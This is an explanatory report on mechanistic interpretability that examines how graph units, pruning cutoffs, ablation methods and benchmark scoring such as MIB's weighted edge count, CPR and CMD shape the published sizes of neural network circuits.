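# How the choice of unit and the pruning cutoff affect reported circuit sizes in neural networks

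## What a circuit is and what its size counts

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how the parts of a trained neural network produce its outputs. Its usual product is a circuit, a subgraph of the model's computation that accounts for the model's behaviour on one task, such as closing a quotation mark or picking the right name to end a sentence. To find a circuit, researchers represent the network as a graph, remove the parts the task does not seem to need, and check that the remainder still performs the task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit operationally, as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance, and acknowledge that this definition depends on the method.

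Papers often report a circuit's size as a number of nodes or edges. A small number is appealing because it suggests that the behaviour uses only a small part of the network and that a person could read the whole explanation. Published sizes vary widely. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges between the large components of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, for a task that involves comparing years. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) use 12 nodes, each about as small as a node can be, to explain how a model closes a string in Python code. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build graphs out of learned features, and a typical graph still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands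 of edges after pruning. Ranking these circuits by size requires first defining a node, which takes some background on the models.

### The transformer as a graph

The language models in this literature are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means the model assigns that token a higher probability of coming next.

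Each layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. Each head moves information from earlier token positions to later ones. The MLP block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to the resulting numbers, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original width.

Heads and MLP blocks do not pass their outputs straight to the next part in line. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and each takes its input from that total. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the rule as

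r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where r(i) is the stream after layer i, a(i) is the output of that layer's attention and m(i) the output of its MLP block. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own. They also show that the output of an attention layer is exactly the sum of what its heads produce one by one, which is why a single head can serve as a separate part.

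The input to a late part of the model is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the parts before it, so a head in layer 2 has a direct connection to the MLP block in layer 9, whatever lies in between. Elhage and colleagues describe such connections with "virtual weights", the product of the matrix with which the early part writes to the residual stream and the matrix with which the late part reads from it. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) builds its graph on the same sum, with an edge from one node to another wherever the first node's output enters the second node's input. Every node therefore has edges to all the nodes downstream of it.

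GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, which makes 156 nodes. Elimadi (2026) reports 32,491 edges for this graph in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, a total that depends partly on how many separate inputs the graph gives each head. Conmy and colleagues point out that a graph's connections must be faithful to what the model computes, but that several graphs of the same model meet this condition. One researcher may treat a head as a single node, while another may split it into its query, key and value activations. Some graphs, including those of Arora and colleagues, have a separate node for every token position, so a unit that matters at three positions adds three nodes to the count.

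### The units

Whole heads and whole MLP blocks, called components here, are the coarsest nodes in common use. There are few of them, so searching for a circuit takes little compute. But a component tends to take part in many unrelated tasks, so a circuit of components shows where a behaviour happens and little about how it happens. Researchers who want to know how it happens divide the model more finely. How finely they divide it is called the granularity of the graph.

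A neuron is one hidden activation in an MLP block, meaning one of the numbers that the nonlinear function passes to the output matrix. Elhage and colleagues estimate that a block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, which gives 3,072 neurons per block.

The literature uses the word "neuron" loosely. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) and *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, call any coordinate of a model's internal vectors a neuron, whether or not a nonlinear function precedes it. This definition includes the coordinates of an MLP block's output, which the narrow definition excludes because it covers only hidden activations. This report uses "neuron" in the narrow sense unless otherwise noted.

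Even the narrow sense leaves room for different counts. Many newer models have gated MLP blocks, in which a neuron's activation is the product of two terms and can be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) treats each such neuron as two features, one per sign, because different input directions produce the positive and negative activations.

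Single neurons often respond to a jumble of unrelated concepts, and this led researchers to learn new units from data. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is an SAE latent. Marks and colleagues write the result as

x = f₁(x)·v₁ + f₂(x)·v₂ + … + b + error(x)

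where the v's are the dictionary's directions, b is a constant, and most of the weights f are zero on any given input. Their dictionaries for Pythia-70M, a small open model, hold 64 latents for every dimension of the vector. The error still amounts to between 1 and 15 percent of the variance. Marks and colleagues keep this remainder in the graph as an error node, which stands for everything the dictionary failed to reconstruct. It adds one to the node count, just as a latent does, though it may contain a good deal of unexplained computation. They concede that error nodes, being high-dimensional and coarse, make a fair comparison with neurons impossible.

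Like an SAE, a transcoder uses a few active entries, called transcoder latents, but an SAE reconstructs the vector it receives, whereas a transcoder takes the input of an MLP block and approximates the block's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used transcoders because SAE latents are hard to trace through an MLP block. An SAE latent is usually a blend of very many neurons, so the path from a latent before the block to a latent after it can involve an unmanageable number of neurons. Transcoder latents replace the block's neurons, so the path no longer has to be traced through them. The contribution of an early latent to a later one is then the early latent's activation times the dot product of its output direction and the later latent's input direction.

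Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents read from the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This simplifies the graph considerably, but about a hundred latents are still active at each token position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges before pruning.

Neurons and learned latents also overlap. Across 13 open-source transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many latents align with a single neuron, both in what activates them and in what they output, and that these latents make up around half or more of the latent activity in late layers. A neuron circuit and a transcoder circuit for the same behaviour may therefore share some components, which are called neurons in one and latents in the other.

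### Switching parts off and scoring the rest

Researchers test a circuit by running the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, which means replacing those activations with other values. The three main kinds of ablation are zero ablation, which uses zeros; mean ablation, which uses each activation's average over a set of inputs; and resample ablation, which uses each activation's value on a different input.

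In indirect object identification (IOI), the best-studied task in the field, a prompt might read "When Anna and Tom went to the market, Tom gave a pear to", and the model should continue with "Anna". For resample ablation, one would run the model on the same sentence with other names and copy activations from that run into the original one. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, regard mean and resample ablation as more principled than setting activations to zero, an arbitrary value that can push the model far outside its normal range. Both methods remove only what varies across the inputs and keep what is constant, such as the general grammar of the sentence, so a circuit that passes such a test has still received grammatical information from components outside it.

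Ablating a node changes what every later node receives from it, while ablating one of its edges changes what only one later node receives. A researcher who ablates edges can therefore keep a node in the circuit and still cut most of its connections.

Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit, under ablation of the rest, reproduces the full model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues introduced a version that Mueller and colleagues adopted for their benchmark:

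f = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

Here m measures performance on the task, C is the circuit, and "empty" is the model with every node ablated. For IOI, m is normally the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Suppose this difference is 4.0 in the full model, 0.5 in the empty one and 3.3 with only the circuit intact. Then f = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80 percent of the logit difference lost when every node is ablated. A score of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means it matches the full model on m. Scores above 1 are possible if the ablated parts had been lowering m.

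The score depends on the baseline. If another kind of ablation left a difference of 1.5 in the empty model, and the circuit's difference were still 3.3, the score would be 1.8 / 2.5 = 0.72. The original study of the IOI circuit used no baseline and divided the circuit's difference by the full model's, which gives 82.5 percent for these numbers.

Researchers usually give each node or edge an attribution score, an estimate of how much it contributes to the output. They then need a cutoff, a rule for when to stop pruning, because a faithfulness score does not determine how much of the model to keep. Conmy and colleagues measure effects directly and delete an edge if removing it shifts the model's predictions by less than a chosen threshold. Arora and colleagues keep the k nodes with the highest attribution scores and vary k. Gao and colleagues look for the smallest circuit that reaches a fixed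 loss on the task. Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by their direct and indirect influence on the output. With their default settings, the number of nodes falls about tenfold and the share of behaviour explained falls by 20 percent. The stopping point can greatly affect circuit size. In Elimadi's results for IOI on a further-trained GPT-2 Small, 1,000 edges were enough for 85 percent faithfulness, but 95 percent took 16,000.

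### One computation, several counts

A toy circuit shows the problem without experimental noise. In it, one attention head feeds one MLP block, which writes to the output. On the task's prompts, four of the block's neurons are active and the others stay at zero. The head affects the output only through the block, so the circuit has no direct edge from the head to the output.

With components as nodes, the circuit consists of the head, the block and the output, so it has 3 nodes and 2 edges. With neurons as nodes, the model's computation is the same, but the circuit consists of the head, four neurons and the output, so it has 6 nodes. It has 8 edges, because the head has an edge to each neuron and each neuron has an edge to the output. A transcoder might represent the block with two active latents and an error node. If error nodes have no incoming edges, as in the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues,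 the circuit then has 5 nodes and 5 edges.

| What stands for the MLP block | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| The whole block | 3 | 2 |
| Four active neurons | 6 | 8 |
| Two transcoder latents and an error node | 5 | 5 |

No fixed factor converts the counts in one row to those in another. For a block with n active neurons, the fine count is n + 2 nodes and 2n edges, while the coarse count is always 3 nodes and 2 edges. With 400 active neurons, the fine count is 402 nodes and 800 edges. Equal counts can be just as misleading. Gao and colleagues also count each read from and write to the residual stream as a node. Under their rules, the simplest possible MLP circuit, a single neuron with one input channel and one output channel, has 3 nodes and 2 edges, the same as the coarse count for the whole block.

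The cutoff affects the count differently at the two levels. Suppose the four neurons supply 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent of the recovered logit difference, and that these contributions add up. A researcher who stops at a faithfulness of 0.8 keeps two neurons and reports 4 nodes and 4 edges. Another who requires 0.95 keeps three neurons and reports 5 nodes and 6 edges. Both would report 3 nodes and 2 edges if they worked with components, because the block is then kept or removed as a whole. The totals also depend on smaller conventions, such as whether the output counts as a node, which it does in the toy count but not in the figure of 156 nodes for GPT-2 Small.

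### Four views on comparing sizes

A circuit's size thus depends on the unit, the graph, the cutoff, the ablation and the evaluation (the prompts, the performance measure and whether the test operates on nodes or single edges). Published work has not settled on one combination of these choices. Miller and colleagues compared seven studies on six features of their ablation tests alone, and no two studies matched on all six.

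Researchers disagree about how to measure and interpret circuit size. Gao and colleagues count edges with the unit and target loss fixed, so a circuit with fewer edges is smaller under the same rules. Mueller and colleagues express each circuit's size as a share of the model's edges, because their benchmark ranks different kinds of circuits against each other. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, aim for a short description of the mechanism, with its length measured in bits. The most sceptical view is that a circuit has no size independent of the test that selects it, since the choice of ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform. Miller and colleagues supply much of the argument for this view.

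## Counting parts directly, with the unit and the loss held fixed

Comparing raw counts is easiest to defend when both come from one study that changes as little as possible between them. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI designed such a study to test whether a transformer with far fewer connections would also have smaller circuits. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to every coordinate of the residual stream. The team trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, kept only the largest entries of every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron in such a model has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many coordinates.

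### Nodes, edges and masks

In this study, a node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a read from or write to one coordinate of the residual stream (a "residual channel"). An attention channel is one coordinate of a head's query, key or value vector. Queries and keys determine which earlier positions the head attends to, and values are what it copies from them. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Pruning keeps or removes a node at all token positions together, so each node counts once no matter how many positions it works at.

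To find a circuit, the team gives every node a mask, which is a switch with one trainable parameter. Turning the switch off mean-ablates the node, with the mean taken over the pretraining data. Training then adjusts the switches to minimise

task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

where c sets the price of a node. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so the team substitutes the slope of a smooth curve when updating the parameters. After training, they search for the number of nodes at which the circuit just meets the target loss. They also rescale and shift the circuit's logits, because pruned models tend to be badly calibrated, and they admit that they are unsure whether this step is principled in general.

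The target loss is 0.15 unless otherwise stated. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right token. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent, since e^(−0.15) ≈ 0.86.

In each of the 20 tasks, the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of Python code. In one task, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, the right choice depends on whether a variable holds a set or a string. The main measure is the geometric mean of the number of edges across tasks. For two tasks with 10 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100, while the ordinary average is 505. Halving the count on one task lowers the score by the same proportion whichever task it is, so a single very large circuit cannot dominate it.

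### The 16-fold difference

Gao and colleagues pruned a sparse model and a dense model with comparable pretraining loss, so the two were about equally good at predicting Python code in general. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. When the team repeated the pruning with stricter target losses, both models needed many more edges, but the ratio between them stayed at roughly 16 at any given loss. This is the best evidence in favour of raw counts, because it shows that the ratio hardly depends on where pruning stops.

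The comparison controls for most of the choices that make circuit sizes hard to compare. Both models have the same kinds of node, and the team tested them on the same tasks with the same ablation and pruning methods. The team also retuned the pruning settings for each combination of model and task, using 256 pruning runs each time. Otherwise, settings that happened to suit the sparse model could have left the dense model with needlessly large circuits.

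Matching the pretraining loss matters just as much. With the total number of parameters fixed, zeroing more weights makes circuits smaller but also makes the model worse, so without matched loss, a model could have smaller circuits simply because it is weaker. Longer training improved the pretraining loss but generally made the pruned circuits larger. The two models are equal only in loss, and a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability.

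Part of the 16-fold difference may come from how the study counts edges. The algorithm removes nodes, and the reported size is the number of nonzero weights left between the surviving nodes. Suppose pruning leaves 10 residual reads, 10 neurons and 10 residual writes. In a dense model, every neuron has a nonzero weight to every read and every write, so the circuit has 100 + 100 = 200 edges, however small some of those weights are. If each neuron in a sparse model has nonzero weights to only two of the reads and two of the writes, the circuit has 40 edges, a fifth as many for the same number of nodes.

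Gao and colleagues say that pruning edges directly would be better, but that they pruned nodes because it was computationally simpler. An algorithm that also dropped weak edges would probably shrink the dense circuits more than the sparse ones, because the dense circuits have more of them. The ratio might then fall below 16, though we can't tell from this experiment by how much. Counting the weak edges is still defensible, because the small weights are part of the dense model and anyone who wants a complete account of the circuit has to show that they can be ignored. The figure of 16 is a solid comparison of these models under node pruning, but a weaker estimate of how much simpler the sparse model's computation is.

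The counts also depend on the search method. When the team ranked nodes by attribution score and kept the top ones, they got much larger circuits at every target loss than with trained masks. A published size is therefore an upper bound on the smallest circuit that would pass the test, and a better algorithm could lower it without any change to the model. The team also warns that numbers from different plots in the paper are difficult to compare, because they ran many experiments at different times with slightly different settings.

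### From the pruned circuit to the drawn circuit

The smallest counts in the paper come from case studies rather than the 20-task average. Gao and colleagues chose three tasks whose circuits looked simple and spent about a day of researcher time on each. That included manually removing the few nodes that the algorithm tends to keep even though they barely affect the loss.

The string-closing circuit is the cleanest of the three. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both kinds of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as a key and the second's as a value. At the end of the string, the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type, so the model closes the string with the matching mark.

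This circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. A connected graph with 12 nodes needs at least 11 edges, so the count must leave out some of the circuit's links. Only weights count as edges. When one block writes to a residual channel and a later block reads from it, the signal passes through no weight in between, so that link isn't counted. The multiplication of a query by a key isn't counted either.

The circuit's four main parts are the two neurons, a query-key channel and a value channel. Together they have 41 edges to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9. Under the paper's definition of an edge, the other 32 must lead to nodes outside the circuit, which pruning has frozen at their means. The team reports all 41 because they hope researchers will be able to trace circuits from the weights alone, without using a task to identify which edges matter, and they are optimistic about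 doing this with 41 edges to sort through.

The bracket-counting circuit, a harder case, determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. A value channel in layer 2 detects opening brackets, and its head averages this signal over the text so far, which gives a rough measure of how deeply the lists are nested. A head in layer 4 then applies a threshold to that measure. The paper's simplified drawing has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but the six channels involved have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The drawing also leaves out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in layer 7 that take part in the behaviour. These add another 1,217 edges, for a total of 1,500.

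Those 59 parts appear to be the ones the team made unnecessary by rescaling. Layer 3's attention writes to the same residual channel as layer 2's and mostly amplifies layer 2's contribution. To check this, they replaced layer 3's contribution to that channel with a linear function of layer 2's. The loss on general text rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set layer 3's contribution to zero. They then deleted layer 3's attention from the circuit and scaled up layer 2's output to compensate. They dealt with the final MLP layer in much the same way, by scaling up a channel that layer 4 writes to.

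This effectively merges several nodes into one, which the pruning algorithm cannot do. Gao and colleagues warn that merging can hide superposition, where a model packs several concepts into the same units, but they judge that here it removed only harmless redundancy. The loss figures mostly support that judgment, though the linear substitute still did about a sixth as much damage as zeroing. Either way, 7 nodes is the size of an edited explanation, so it is not comparable with counts that come straight from an algorithm, including those behind the 16-fold result.

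For the third task, tracking a variable's type, the team describes a two-step algorithm that uses seven attention channels with 100 edges to the rest of the network. They think this circuit may be difficult to understand without data from the task, and they are more pessimistic about the bracket circuit.

The drawn circuits have predictive value. If the model averages its bracket signal over the text, a long list should dilute the signal and make the model fail to detect that it is inside a nested list. The unpruned model fails in this way, and so do dense models of similar ability. In a separate test on the automatically pruned circuits, the team ablated only the circuit's nodes, and performance on the task dropped sharply. These results are good evidence that the nodes matter and that the account of bracket counting is broadly right. However, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable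 yet unfaithful*, a LessWrong post, offers evidence that such pruning can find circuits that the original model does not contain. The two tests are also little evidence of whether the bracket circuit has 7 nodes or 70.

Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability. In one experiment, they restricted each node in a circuit to two possible values and measured how much task performance fell. If a circuit still performs well under this restriction, a reader needs to know only whether each node is high or low, not its exact activation. The results were noisy, but models with more nonzero weights generally lost less performance, even though their circuits were larger. Understanding a circuit with fewer edges may therefore require knowing each node's activation more exactly.

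### The comparison with SAE circuits

In their review of earlier work, Gao and colleagues say that Marks and colleagues can explain behaviour only with circuits of thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges. The enormous apparent improvement, to a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 edges, comes from comparing raw counts across two studies, and the larger counts are hard to find in the earlier work.

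Marks and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement, in which a model chooses between verb forms such as "has" and "have". They report that about 100 nodes account for most of Pythia-70M's performance, and about 500 for most of the performance of Gemma-2-2B, a larger open model from Google. They also examined circuits by hand, using a threshold that kept them small enough to annotate. These had 86 nodes for Pythia and 223 for Gemma, each at a faithfulness of 0.21. For a classifier that guesses a person's profession from a biography, they found circuits of 67 and 46 SAE latents.

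Two of these figures seem inconsistent, since 86 nodes recover only a fifth of Pythia's performance but about 100 recover most of it. This is probably because the second figure summarises four types of sentence, while the 86-node circuit handles only one of them, agreement across a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like").

The thousands of nodes in the remark must therefore refer to something other than these circuits, probably SAE circuits much closer to full faithfulness, which would be larger. They could also refer to the model's "neurons" in the loose sense, but this is less likely because the remark is explicitly about SAE features. Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 of these neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to explain half the performance, although Arora and colleagues later found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough on the same benchmark.

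Neither the 2024 version nor the 2025 conference version of the paper states the total number of edges in its text, but the number of nodes limits it. A graph where signals travel only forwards can have at most n(n − 1)/2 edges for n nodes, which is 3,655 for the 86-node circuit, 24,753 for the 223-node circuit and 124,750 for a circuit of 500 nodes. A circuit with 200,000 edges needs at least 633 nodes. "Hundreds of thousands of edges" is therefore consistent with "thousands of nodes", but not with any of the SAE circuits whose sizes Marks and colleagues give in their text.

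Even with agreed figures, the two studies differ in nearly every condition that affects a count.

| Condition | Gao and colleagues | Marks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Sparse models trained on Python for the study | Existing dense models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B |
| Task | Two-way choices in Python code | Subject-verb agreement in English |
| Node | Neuron, attention channel, residual read or write | SAE latent or error node |
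| Token positions | One node for all positions | A separate node for each position |
| Edge | Any nonzero weight between kept nodes | A connection whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold |
| Search | Masks trained on the task | Ranking by estimated effect |
| Ablation | Mean over pretraining data | Mean over task data, position by position |
| Stopping point | Task loss of 0.15 | An effect threshold, with faithfulness measured afterwards |

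Some of these differences inflate the SAE counts. The SAE circuits have a separate node for each token position. The SAEs also cover the residual stream at every layer, so a concept that merely persists across layers can be counted several times. The search also relies on attribution scores, and in Gao and colleagues' own models, this kind of method produced much larger circuits than trained masks did.

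Other differences make the SAE counts smaller. A faithfulness of 0.21 is a lenient standard, and error nodes also lower the count. Marks and colleagues also tested only the later two thirds of each circuit, because nodes in early layers tend to respond to particular words, and the test sentences contained different words.

The choice of ablation has an effect in the same direction. A mean over task data already contains the information that a verb is due, so the circuit does not have to compute it. A mean over pretraining data contains much less of this information. Gao and colleagues had seen a large effect of this kind in early experiments, where resample ablation between matched prompts made good scores much easier to get but produced less satisfying circuits. In the variable-type task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so the resampled activations still contained the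 name, and the test could not detect the part of the circuit that copies it.

Nobody has measured these effects, so we cannot correct the published sizes for them to make a fair comparison. Sparse training may well produce smaller circuits than SAEs do. A proper test would train SAEs on a dense model that matches the sparse one in pretraining loss, then prune both with the same masks, ablation and target loss on the same Python tasks. Neither paper includes such a test. The 16-fold comparison comes closest, but the nodes in its dense model were neurons and channels, not SAE latents.

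## Expressing every circuit as a share of the model's edges

Gao and colleagues could compare raw counts because they fixed the unit in advance. A benchmark that ranks methods from many teams can't compare raw counts, because some methods keep or drop whole nodes, others select single edges, and others keep only part of a node's output. For MIB, Mueller and colleagues therefore convert all of these into edges before calculating each circuit's share of the model's edges. This conversion is the most explicit attempt so far to put different kinds of circuit on one scale.

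### The weighted edge count

The nodes in MIB's graph are components. Each outputs a vector, and a "channel" here means one coordinate of that vector. A circuit can keep all of a node's channels or only some of them. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, give the size of a circuit C as

|C| = sum over all edges (u, v) in C of (channels of u in C) / (all channels of u)

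An edge from u to v counts as 1 if the circuit keeps all of u's channels, and as 0.5 if it keeps half of them. Keeping a node means keeping all its outgoing edges. The circuit's share is the sum of these edge values divided by the total number of edges in the model's graph, expressed as a percentage. When two models have different totals, the one with the larger circuit by edge count can have the smaller share.

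Suppose a graph has 1,324 edges, and one of its heads has 46 outgoing edges and 512 channels.

| What the circuit keeps of the head | Weighted edge count | Share of the graph |
|---|---|---|
| The whole head | 46 | 3.5% |
| One channel, with all 46 edges | 0.09 | 0.007% |
| One edge, with all 512 channels | 1 | 0.08% |

All three rows come from counting links between a channel and a receiving node, then dividing by 512 to get the weighted edge count. The whole head has 46 × 512 = 23,552 links, the single channel has 46, and the single edge has 512. The formula therefore measures how much of the model's internal bandwidth a circuit keeps, in the same way for all three kinds of circuit.

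Bandwidth is a poor guide to how much there is to explain, though. About eleven channels count as one edge in this example, but a full explanation of them would have to cover their effects on 46 other nodes. The formula also leaves out what happens inside a node. In the 32,491-edge graph of GPT-2 Small, a head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges: 396 to the query, key and value inputs of the 132 later heads, 12 to MLP blocks and one to the output. The first MLP block has 408. It counts for slightly less than the head beside it, despite having 3,072 neurons, because its channels are the coordinates of its output and its neurons aren't counted.

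### Two scores in place of one cutoff

A circuit's size means little without its faithfulness, and the choice of a single cutoff could determine which method scores best. MIB therefore tests nine circuits from each method, which keep at most 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the model. The full model is the tenth point. At each size, MIB applies resample ablation, using activations from a counterfactual prompt, and computes the baseline-corrected faithfulness score.

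Two scores summarise the series. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and a horizontal line at 1, and lower is better. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) writes them as sums over the nine intervals between neighbouring sizes:

CPR = sum of (s(j+1) − s(j)) × (F(j) + F(j+1)) / 2

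CMD = sum of (s(j+1) − s(j)) × (|1 − F(j)| + |1 − F(j+1)|) / 2

Here s(j) is the j-th size as a share of the model's edges, and F(j) is the faithfulness of the circuit of that size.

CPR and CMD treat circuits that outperform the model differently. A faithfulness of 1.2 raises CPR, but it adds as much to CMD as a faithfulness of 0.8 does, because CMD is symmetric around the full model's performance, as *Query Circuits* (2025) notes. Arad and colleagues suggest using CPR to find the parts that make a model good at a task, and CMD to explain everything the model does on the task, including the parts that hurt performance. A very high CPR can mean that a circuit behaves quite unlike the model. On IOI in Gemma-2, one standard method has a CPR of 3.20, so its circuits have more than three times the full model's effect on average over the range of sizes.

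The sizes count unequally in the average because the formulas weight each interval between sizes by its width. Six of the nine intervals lie below 10 percent of the model's edges, where they fill only a tenth of the range. The circuit with half the model's edges determines 40 percent of the score, compared with less than 1 percent for the circuit with 1 percent of the edges.

Suppose the circuits from two methods recover nothing below a certain size and match the model exactly from that size up. Method A needs 1 percent of the edges, and method B needs 10 percent. A's circuits are ten times smaller, but A's CMD is about 0.01 and B's is about 0.07. A method whose circuits recover nothing at any size short of the full model has a CMD of 0.75 and a CPR of 0.25. That CPR comes entirely from the straight line between 0 at half the edges and 1 at all of them. Random rankings of edges score close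 to these values. Their CMD ranges from 0.68 to 0.75 on the four language models in the benchmark, and *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) reports their average CPR as 0.27.

This weighting is backwards for anyone who wants circuits small enough to read. Half of GPT-2 Small's graph is more than 16,000 edges, which is more than anyone would try to interpret by hand. A logarithmic axis from 0.1 to 100 percent would give each tenfold change in size a third of the range, and A's advantage over B would then be large. *Query Circuits* points out that testing more sizes makes the estimate of CMD more precise, but sizes below 10 percent would still cover only a tenth of the range, however many were tested. CPR and CMD prevent a single cutoff from deciding the ranking, but they give very little weight to the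 sizes at which circuits are most useful.

### Why edge methods scored higher than node methods

The most common methods in MIB rank edges with gradients. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores an edge from u to v as

(output of u on the original prompt − output of u on the counterfactual prompt) · (gradient of the model's output with respect to v's input)

This estimates how much the output would change if v received u's counterfactual output. One backward pass is enough to score every edge. EAP-IG, a variant that uses integrated gradients, averages gradients at several points between the two prompts. Node attribution patching (NAP) and NAP-IG score whole nodes in much the same way.

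Edge methods generally did better. These are CPR scores from the table that Arad and colleagues compiled:

| Task and model | EAP-IG (edges) | NAP-IG (nodes) |
|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 1.85 | 0.76 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 1.63 | 0.29 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 | 2.08 | 0.42 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 | 0.98 | 0.26 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | 1.64 | 1.71 |
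| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | 1.05 | 1.87 |

Over all 11 combinations of task and model, EAP-IG averages 1.56 and NAP-IG averages 0.89. Mueller and colleagues attribute the gap to the size measure, which counts each node as many edges, so a node method reaches the size limit sooner.

Including a whole node can take many edges, depending on where the node is in the model. A budget of 1 percent allows a circuit in GPT-2 Small 324 edges, which is too few to include even one first-layer head, with its 409 outgoing edges. A last-layer head has only 2, since it feeds only the last MLP block and the output. The first-layer head has about 200 times as many because more nodes are downstream of it, not because it is 200 times harder to explain.

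Many of those 409 edges also have no effect in a node circuit. If the receiving node is outside the circuit, the test replaces that node's output with its counterfactual value, so the node's input makes no difference. MIB's rule counts these edges anyway. It would be reasonable to count every edge between nodes in the circuit, because a node method doesn't determine which of those edges are needed. One practical advantage of MIB's rule is that the number of edges it counts for a node doesn't depend on which other nodes are in the circuit.

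### The 2025 shared task

In 2025, BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, invited researchers to submit new methods to the benchmark. The organisers kept the weighted edge count and both scores, and tested the submissions on prompts that the participants had not seen. Three teams submitted eight methods to the circuit track. These methods improved how edges are scored and chosen, but did not settle whether edges are the right unit.

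Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined existing methods in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaging the scores from three variants of EAP with those from a slower method that trains a mask for each edge. Over three combinations of task and model, the average CPR rose from 1.59 for EAP-IG to 1.83, while the average CMD stayed at 0.03. Their tuning probably favoured this outcome, because they chose settings for the trained masks by minimising CMD minus CPR. CPR was above 1 and CMD only a few hundredths, so the difference depended mostly on CPR.

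Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in a paper with the same main title, studied how edges are selected. They noticed that MIB's code ranks edges by score when it computes CPR but by absolute score when it computes CMD. One set of scores therefore produces two series of circuits, and a method's 1 percent circuit for CPR may differ from its 1 percent circuit for CMD. Ranking by absolute score can also select too many edges that work against the right answer, which makes the circuit less faithful.

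Their remedy has three parts. They recompute the scores on resampled training data and discard edges whose scores have an unstable sign. They reserve a fixed proportion of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and fill the rest by absolute value. They also replace the usual greedy selection with an integer linear program, which finds the best set of edges within the budget. On most tasks, their CMD was within 0.01 of EAP-IG's. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, however, it was 0.45 against EAP-IG's 0.14, even though their CPR was higher, at 1.22 against 1.05.

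Small differences in CMD are hard to interpret. A method whose circuits recover nothing at any size up to 1 percent of the edges, but match the model from 2 percent on, has a CMD of only 0.014. Another method could get the same score by matching the model at every size except half the edges, where its faithfulness is 0.965. Someone looking for a small circuit would strongly prefer the second method.

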